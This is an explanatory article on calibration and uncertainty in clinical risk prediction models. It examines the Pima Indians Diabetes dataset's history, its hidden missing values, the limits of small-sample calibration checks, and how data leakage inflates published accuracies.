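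| ICI | 0.018 | 0.009 to 0.027 | 0.002 to 0.034 | 68% |
| C* | 0.018 | 0.009 to 0.027 | below 0.001 to 0.035 | 70% |
| Calibration slope | 1.13 | 0.91 to 1.34 | 0.67 to 1.58 | 78% |

Including model uncertainty makes the interval for the slope about twice as wide but barely changes the one for the Brier score. The slope is more sensitive because it depends directly on the size of the coefficients, while the Brier score depends mostly on which validation patients happened to die. For net benefit, the model's share of the uncertainty rises as the threshold falls, to 39% at a threshold of 5% and 58% at 2%.

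The usual interval for the O/E ratio excludes 1, so this particular model almost certainly overestimates risk in the US region. The wider interval includes 1, so a model developed in the same way on other patients might not overestimate it. A hospital about to install this exact equation therefore needs the usual interval, while the wider one is more useful to a guideline committee that expects later versions of the model.

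Sadatsafavi and colleagues then varied the development and validation sample sizes from 680 to 20,415 patients. When the two samples were the same size, the validation sample contributed more of the variance for the Brier score, log score, AUC-ROC and net benefit. For the calibration measures, the two samples contributed roughly equally. A team that wants to know whether a modeling approach gives well-calibrated risks may therefore need more patients in both samples.

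The wider intervals still omit most of the sources of variation that Barreñada and colleagues examined. They reflect the uncertainty that comes from a limited sample, but not the uncertainty that comes from the modeling strategy, including the choice of predictors. The method also requires the model's covariance matrix, a set of bootstrap models or something equivalent, which developers often do not publish.

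### Whether doctors and patients should see the interval

Riley and colleagues recommended in 2025 that researchers report the uncertainty of a risk model's predictions. They argue that an interval shows how strong the evidence behind an estimate is, which helps reviewers and guideline bodies decide whether to endorse a model. Intervals can also show that a model is less reliable for some groups. In one model they cite, for cancer patients starting chemotherapy, predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for patients from other ethnic groups. For an individual, a very wide interval may be a good reason to seek another test or not to use the model.

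Patient groups consulted about the uncertainty in an individual's predicted risk generally wanted to be told about it. One member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant giving a "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable the figure had been. This person thought that knowing the interval might have changed the treatment and would have left the family better informed, but accepted that some patients would not want the information.

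Others oppose showing intervals or urge caution. A 30% risk already means the outcome is uncertain, and a range around it adds a second kind of uncertainty that is harder to explain to a patient. An international group that sets standards for patient decision aids warns that this information may be distressing and hard to understand. A review of how doctors communicate uncertainty found that people's reactions may depend on their personality and values and on how the doctor presents the uncertainty.

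Another argument, from decision theory, is that if a patient must decide now, the best choice depends on the average of the plausible risks and not on their spread. For the patient with a risk of 0.30 and an interval from 0.21 to 0.41, a doctor with a 10% treatment threshold would recommend treatment at either end of the interval. With a 25% threshold, there is a 16% chance that the true risk is below the threshold, but treatment is still the better choice on average.

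*Uncertainty and Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (2021) calculates how much net benefit is lost to such uncertainty because the development sample was limited. The same reasoning gives a loss of about 0.005 for this patient at the 25% threshold, equivalent to missing five true positives per 1,000 such patients. A team can use this figure to judge whether more data is worth collecting, without showing anyone an interval.

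Riley and colleagues reply that accounting for uncertainty can change the estimate itself. They describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The original model gives 5.1%, but his average risk across bootstrap models is 4.7%, so he would decline the biopsy. This example is not conclusive, because 4.7% may not be the better estimate. Half the bootstrap models gave him a risk below 4.3%, so they tended to give him lower risks than the original model did, and overfitting in the bootstrap models could cause that.

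The case for giving intervals to people who assess models is stronger than the case for showing them to every patient, and Riley and colleagues do not recommend showing them by default. The same interval can mean different things to different people. Riley and colleagues give the example of a prostate cancer risk of 0.5% with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. A man of 85 with several other illnesses might find the whole range low enough to avoid a biopsy, while a healthy man of 40 might want more tests because of the upper limit.

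Barreñada and colleagues also want doctors to acknowledge uncertainty when they discuss risks, but their results show that a standard interval can greatly understate it. A patient who sees a narrow interval may reasonably assume that it covers every source of error. A tool that displays an interval should explain that it allows for chance in the development sample, but not for differences between hospitals or for other reasonable ways of building the model.

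## What the Pima Indians Diabetes data can and cannot show

The Pima Indians Diabetes data are a free public dataset that machine learning courses and papers have used for decades to demonstrate risk models. The dataset has one record for each of 768 women, 268 of whom (34.9%) developed diabetes. A calibration check on it takes minutes, but how much the check can establish depends on which women are included, how complete their records are and how much the results could vary by chance.

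### The women and the outcome

All the women in the data were at least 21 years old, of Pima heritage and living near Phoenix, Arizona. The data come from a study run by the US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases (NIDDK). NIDDK's *Pima Indians Diabetes Database* (1990), the description that accompanies the file, lists eight predictors: number of pregnancies, blood glucose and insulin two hours into a glucose tolerance test, diastolic blood pressure, thickness of the skin fold over the triceps, body mass index (BMI), age, and a "diabetes pedigree function". The pedigree function is a score for diabetes among a woman's relatives that gives close relatives more weight.

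The event is a diagnosis of diabetes within five years of the recorded examination. A diagnosis required a two-hour glucose of at least 200 mg/dl at a later examination, or a similar finding in routine care. The highest glucose value in the file is 199, just below the diagnostic limit, as one would expect if the file includes only women who did not yet have diabetes. Some papers therefore appear to be mistaken in treating the outcome as diabetes that a woman already has.

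The 35% event rate is probably higher than the rate in the community. *Diabetes incidence and prevalence in Pima Indians* (1978) followed 3,733 Pima people aged five or over and found 26.5 new cases per 1,000 person-years, adjusted for age and sex. At that rate, about 12% of people would develop diabetes in five years. A five-year risk of 35% requires about 86 cases per 1,000 person-years, more than three times the rate in the study. Age explains part of the gap, because the file leaves out children and because incidence in women peaked at about 50.

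Selection may explain some of the rest. NIDDK mentions "several constraints" on which records came from the larger database. A woman counts as free of diabetes only if she kept testing negative for five years, so a woman who left the study after three years without a diagnosis has no usable outcome, while one diagnosed in the second year does. A rule like this tends to remove more women without diabetes than with it, which has the same effect as undersampling. If selection accounted for the whole gap between 12% and 35%, a model fitted to the file would give odds nearly four times too high, even for Pima women of that period. Cross-validation could not reveal this, because the held-out women went through the same selection.

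### How the data came to be reused

The people the dataset calls Pima call themselves Akimel O'odham, or River People. Radin (2017), in *Digital Natives*, traces how their medical records became a dataset for testing algorithms. In the late nineteenth century, upstream dams and diversions cut off the river water their farms depended on. Famine followed, and the government then sent canned and processed food as aid. Members of the community have blamed these changes for the later rise in obesity and diabetes.

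A government survey of arthritis in 1963 found a surprisingly high rate of diabetes on the Gila River reservation. In 1965, researchers began inviting every resident aged five or over to an examination about every two years. They planned to continue for ten years but went on for more than forty.

Smith and colleagues first used the 768 records for machine learning in *Using the ADAP Learning Algorithm to Forecast the Onset of Diabetes Mellitus* (1988). They trained an early neural network on 576 cases and tested it on the other 192, where its sensitivity and specificity were both 76%. At the overall event rate, about 67 of those 192 women would have developed diabetes, so the sensitivity was uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. In 1990, Vincent Sigillito of Johns Hopkins University donated the data to a public repository at the University of California, Irvine. The dataset's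 page had almost 260,000 views by March 2017.

Radin mainly objects that the data became separated from the people who provided them. Researchers used the records to refine algorithms for unrelated purposes, including one that predicts manhole fires in New York. The participants had no say in this. They had received medical care and, from the 1990s, also $50, transport and a meal for each examination. But the research program added large-scale prevention only after critics said that observation alone had not helped them. In 2009 the Gila River Indian Community passed a medical research ordinance that requires researchers to state who will own the data and who will control their later use. Radin asked to interview the community's health committee, got no reply, and treats that silence as the community's right.

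Removing names from the records protected the women's privacy but did not give them or their community any control over the data. The history also limits the purpose of a calibration check on these data. Such a check normally serves the people who will receive the predictions, but most Pima papers come from researchers who have no plans to offer their models to anyone at Gila River.

Radin recounts that in 1995 the machine learning researcher Lorenza Saitta criticized the repository for encouraging dull papers that reported small improvements from small changes to existing algorithms. With a dataset of this size, many such improvements are too small to distinguish from chance.

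### Zeros that stand for missing values

Some women in the file have a recorded blood pressure or BMI of 0, although NIDDK's description says that no values are missing. *Pima Indians Diabetes Database*, in the documentation of the R package mlbench, points out these zeros. The package also offers a corrected version in which zeros in five of the variables count as missing.

| Variable | Zeros that mean missing | Share of the 768 women |
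|---|---|---|
| Insulin | 374 | 49% |
| Skin fold thickness | 227 | 30% |
| Blood pressure | 35 | 5% |
| BMI | 11 | 1% |
| Glucose | 5 | 1% |

A zero for the number of pregnancies is a real value.

Treating the other zeros as measurements badly distorts the data. NIDDK gives an average insulin of 79.8, which includes the 374 zeros. The average among the women whose insulin was measured is about 156.

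Removing incomplete records is also a problem, because only 392 women have a value for every variable. Another common version leaves out the insulin variable and keeps 532 complete records, which the learning site Quantargo describes as a training set of 200 and a test set of 332. Two papers that report results on "the Pima data" may therefore have tested on quite different groups of women.

### How precise a check can be

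Many papers set aside 20% of the data for testing, which is 154 women with about 54 events. Others use cross-validation and pool the predictions for all 768 women. The table gives results from the earlier formulas for a perfectly calibrated model with an AUC-ROC of 0.80, a typical value for these data. The ranges show where 95% of results would fall by chance.

| Measure | 154 women, 54 events | 768 women, 268 events |
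|---|---|---|
| Women in each of ten bins | 15 | 77 |
| Event rate in a bin with a true rate of 35% | 24 points either way | 11 points either way |
| O/E ratio | 0.81 to 1.24 | 0.91 to 1.10 |
| Calibration slope | 0.64 to 1.36 | 0.84 to 1.16 |
| AUC-ROC | 0.72 to 0.88 | 0.765 to 0.835 |
| Average ECE with ten bins | 0.08 | 0.04 |

A reliability diagram with ten bins of 15 women is nearly useless. A bin with a true event rate of 35% could easily have an observed rate anywhere from 11% to 59%, so even a perfectly calibrated model would produce a jagged line. A team that tried several random splits could publish a calibration slope of 0.7 or 1.3 for the same model, depending on which split it chose.

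The ECE is especially easy to misread because a model can have an ECE of 0.08 on one test split by chance, even if it has no calibration error. Pooling all 768 predictions halves the part of the ECE due to chance, but reducing that part to 0.01 would require data from about 11,000 women.

Pooled predictions from the whole file can give a useful estimate of the calibration slope, even though they cannot support a detailed calibration curve. A confidence interval for the slope 0.3 wide, the target in the COVID-19 example, would require about 910 women, not many more than the file contains.

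### A naive Bayes model before and after recalibration

*Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (Garcia, Noriega de la Colina and colleagues, 2026) reports calibration as well as discrimination on these data. The researchers wanted a model that a clinician could check by hand. Their method, Bernoulli naive Bayes, turns each predictor into a yes/no question, such as whether glucose is above 127. For each of a woman's answers, it divides how common that answer is among women with diabetes by how common it is among women without diabetes. It then multiplies the overall odds of diabetes by these ratios to get her predicted odds.

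Each cutoff was the value that most clearly separated the two outcomes in a chi-squared test. In ten-fold cross-validation, the cutoffs were chosen again within each set of training folds, which avoided leakage. The pooled predictions for the held-out women had an AUC-ROC of 0.794 (95% confidence interval 0.760 to 0.826), or 0.800 for a version that skips a woman's missing values instead of filling them in.

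The calibration results compare the model's original risks with the same risks after beta calibration:

| Measure | Original risks | After beta calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk (event rate 34.9%) | 37.3% | 34.8% |
| Calibration slope | 0.529 | 0.825 |
| Intercept, joint fit | −0.281 | −0.060 |
| Brier score | 0.182 | 0.172 |

Garcia and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these measures, but we estimate that the interval for the slope of the original risks is about 0.44 to 0.62. This is well below 1, so the risks are clearly too extreme. Naive Bayes often has this problem because it counts related predictors, such as a high BMI and a thick skin fold, as separate evidence. Its slope was only 0.16 on a breast cancer dataset with 30 predictors, many of them different measurements of the same cells.

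The improvement in the slope is also real. Both slopes come from the same women, so chance affects them in much the same way. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole 0.010 fall in the Brier score. The fall is smaller than the uncertainty in either score alone, but the scores share the same outcomes, so the standard error of their difference is only about 0.003.

The data provide much less evidence about the average risk. The original O/E ratio was 0.94 (interval about 0.85 to 1.03), so the average predicted risk may already have been right. A negative intercept from the joint fit does not reliably indicate overprediction, although Garcia and colleagues interpret it that way. After beta calibration, this intercept was still slightly negative even though the average predicted risk almost exactly matched the event rate.

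The slope after beta calibration has an interval of about 0.69 to 0.96, so the risks were probably still somewhat too extreme. One likely reason is that the team fitted the correction to predictions for the same women whose data had trained the model, which made it too mild. Fitting it to out-of-fold predictions within the training data should bring the slope closer to 1.

#### One woman's risk

In a worked example, the paper calculates a 97% risk of diabetes for a 54-year-old woman with a glucose of 171 and a BMI of 45.4, but it does not recalibrate that estimate. Recalibrating with the reported slope and intercept lowers it to about 83%, so a clinician who followed the printed steps would give the woman a risk that is too high by the paper's own results.

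The example also shows how easy it is to overlook missing values. It gives the share of women with diabetes who had insulin above 120 as 38% (101 of 267). But only 129 of the 267 had an insulin measurement, so the calculation counts the rest as having low insulin. Among the women with a measurement, the share was 78%. The error barely changes this woman's risk, because the same error occurs among women without diabetes and the two largely cancel out.

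Converting each predictor to yes or no creates another problem, which the slope does not measure. A glucose of 128 instead of 126 multiplies a woman's predicted odds by about 6.5, or by about 2.7 after a correction for the slope, but real risk does not jump like this. The cutoff is also uncertain. It ranged from 112 to 159 when Garcia and colleagues repeated the choice on bootstrap samples, so the model's prediction for a woman at 130 depends heavily on which women were in the data.

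#### Comparing models on the same women

Garcia and colleagues also tried nine other ways of choosing the cutoffs. The AUC-ROC ranged from 0.775 to 0.799, and no method differed significantly from the chi-squared one. The ten methods may not be equally good, but a sample of 768 women is too small to detect a difference between them.

Some comparisons found larger differences between models. With missing values replaced by averages, a random forest reached an AUC-ROC of 0.83 and a neural network 0.84, both significantly better than naive Bayes at 0.80. In another comparison, which also selected predictors, the random forest reached only 0.81 and the difference was no longer significant. Removing incomplete records raised the AUC-ROC of naive Bayes from 0.79 to 0.83, as large a gain as switching to the neural network. Differences in AUC-ROC between papers that prepared the data differently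 may therefore reflect the preparation more than the models.

### Accuracies near 97%

Garcia and colleagues re-ran more than 20 published models on the Pima data and got AUC-ROCs between 0.70 and 0.85. These did not always match the published values, and one support vector machine reached only 0.73 instead of 0.841. A calibrated model with an AUC-ROC of 0.80 to 0.85 would classify about 75% to 79% of the women correctly, compared with 65% for predicting that none of them has diabetes.

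Some papers report far higher figures. *Next-generation diabetes diagnosis and personalized diet-activity management* reports 97% accuracy, 96% precision and 95% recall for a random forest. A lucky test split is very unlikely to explain this, because if a model got 149 of 154 women right, its true accuracy in similar women would almost certainly be above 90%. Either the model used information that the other models did not, or the test was easier than it should have been.

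Several common steps make the test easier, and for these data we can estimate by how much:

- **Filling in missing values by outcome.** Suppose an analyst replaces missing insulin with one median for women who developed diabetes and another for women who did not. A decision tree can then read the outcome directly from the insulin value of 374 women. If it classifies 79% of the others correctly, its overall accuracy is about 89%.
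- **Oversampling before the split.** Copying women with diabetes at random until there are 500 such records means that about two-thirds of those in a 20% test set have an identical copy in the training set.
- **Removing difficult patients.** If a team dropped the 21% of women whom a model with 79% accuracy gets wrong, its accuracy among the rest would be 100%.

The last of these is part of at least one published method. *A Fusion-Based Machine Learning Approach* lists earlier diabetes models with accuracies from 72% to about 90%, and describes a clustering step that "successfully eliminates incorrect samples from the dataset". A clinic cannot exclude patients with unexpected outcomes when it makes predictions, because those outcomes have not happened yet.

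A reader can't tell from the random forest's 97% accuracy alone which step, if any, was responsible. The reader also needs to know how the team filled in missing values, whether it balanced the classes before or after splitting the data, and how many women were in the test set. If a paper doesn't report these details, its accuracy should not count as evidence that the model works.

### The Pima data as an external test set

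Parvez and Mufti (2025), in *Generalizable Diabetes Risk Stratification via Hybrid Machine Learning Models*, developed two models on 100,000 records from Kaggle and then applied them, unchanged, to the 768 women. The design is sound, but the results are hard to believe. The better model, which combined XGBoost and a random forest, had an AUC-ROC of 0.990 and an accuracy of 96%.

The Kaggle and Pima data share only three predictors: age, BMI and glucose. The Kaggle data include HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months), smoking, high blood pressure and heart disease, which the Pima file lacks. Parvez and Mufti say they matched the Pima variables to the model's inputs, but they don't say what they entered for the missing ones. Their model used three of the eight Pima predictors and was not trained on Pima women, yet it made only about 31 errors. None of the models that Garcia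 and colleagues trained on Pima women exceeded an AUC-ROC of 0.85, though most used all eight predictors.

The outcomes differ too. The Kaggle data record whether a person has diabetes, while the Pima file records whether a woman without diabetes was diagnosed later. A model that detects existing diabetes from high blood sugar should do worse at predicting a later diagnosis.

Parvez and Mufti say that they used SMOTE only on the training data. Yet they describe their Kaggle evaluation data as balanced, with 50% of records having diabetes, when only 8.5% of the original Kaggle records do. The evaluation data must therefore also have been changed. If synthetic patients were created before the split, some would closely resemble patients in the test set. This could inflate the Kaggle results but would not explain the Pima results.

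The paper concludes that calibration was "acceptable" for the Pima women, but it doesn't give the Brier score, slope or intercept it said it would report. There is reason to expect miscalibration. Balancing the classes in the Kaggle data, where the event rate is 8.5%, multiplies the predicted odds by about 11, and the event rate in the Pima data is four times as high. These two effects might partly cancel out in the average risk, but only by chance.

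### Suitable and unsuitable uses

The data are good for teaching because a student can fit a model, find the hidden missing values, produce out-of-fold predictions, draw a smoothed curve and calculate every measure within an hour. By comparing several random splits, the student can also learn how misleading a small test set can be.

The Pima data can also reveal large calibration errors. With 154 women in the test set, the standard error of the calibration intercept is about 0.2, so a single split would usually detect the shift of about −0.62 that comes from fully balancing the classes. It would also detect a slope of 0.53, like the one Garcia and colleagues found, but it could not distinguish a slope of 0.83 from 1.

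The data set is too small to rank recalibration methods that perform similarly. Suppose that one method gives the correct risks and another is wrong by 2 percentage points for every woman. Their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.0004, while the standard error of the difference in 768 women would be about 0.0006. A study would need about 13,000 women to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If beta calibration beats logistic recalibration on these data only in the third decimal place of the Brier score, the difference is probably due to chance.

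Subgroup checks fail for the same reason. About half the women (367) were 28 or younger, and 71 of them developed diabetes. Even if a model were perfectly calibrated for this group, its O/E ratio could range from about 0.81 to 1.23 in pooled predictions, and from about 0.63 to 1.6 in a single test split. The ranges would be wider for smaller groups, and the dataset includes no men.

The data also cannot support risk estimates for other populations today. Rogers, McCall and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging AI to improve disease screening among American Indians*, found that papers using Pima data often overlooked how common diabetes was in the community. Their example is a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. If 40% of people have the disease, three-quarters of the positive results are correct, but if 10% have it, only a third are.

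The gap can be much larger. McNulty (2026), in *Machine learning model predicts T2D risk up to 10 years before onset*, describes a model built from US health records. Its average predicted risk of type 2 diabetes within one year was 1.03%, and 1.01% of people developed it. If that rate stayed constant, about 5% would develop diabetes in five years, compared with 35% in the Pima file. Lower glucose and BMI would reduce a Pima model's predictions for such people, but not necessarily by the right amount.

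### Larger datasets

Several larger datasets available to researchers would allow a better check. The table shows how much the O/E ratio of a perfectly calibrated model would vary by chance with 20% of each dataset set aside for testing.

| Dataset | People | Events | O/E ratio in a 20% test set | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima | 768 | 268 diabetes | 0.81 to 1.24 | Small, selected, many missing values |
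| Strong Heart Study, phase V | 2,468 | 631 diabetes | 0.86 to 1.16 | Many participants are related |
| NHANES, as used by Pall and colleagues | 15,685 | about 2,900 diabetes | 0.93 to 1.08 | Existing diabetes, no follow-up |
| GUSTO | 40,830 | 2,851 deaths | 0.92 to 1.08 | Trial patients from the early 1990s |
| BRFSS, as used by Pall and colleagues | 1,285,783 | about 171,000 diabetes | 0.99 to 1.01 | People report their own diagnoses |

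The Strong Heart Study is the closest alternative for research on American Indian health. It covers 12 tribes in Arizona, Oklahoma and the Dakotas. Rogers and colleagues urge developers to work with the communities when they build models from such data. Relatives share genes and habits, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated people. The true range for the O/E ratio is therefore somewhat wider than the table shows.

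GUSTO is the best choice in the table for comparing recalibration methods, because it is large and records what happened to each patient over a fixed period. For diabetes, NHANES has laboratory measurements, but a model fitted to it estimates who has diabetes now, not who will develop it. BRFSS could be used to estimate an O/E ratio to within 1%, but only for self-reported diagnoses.
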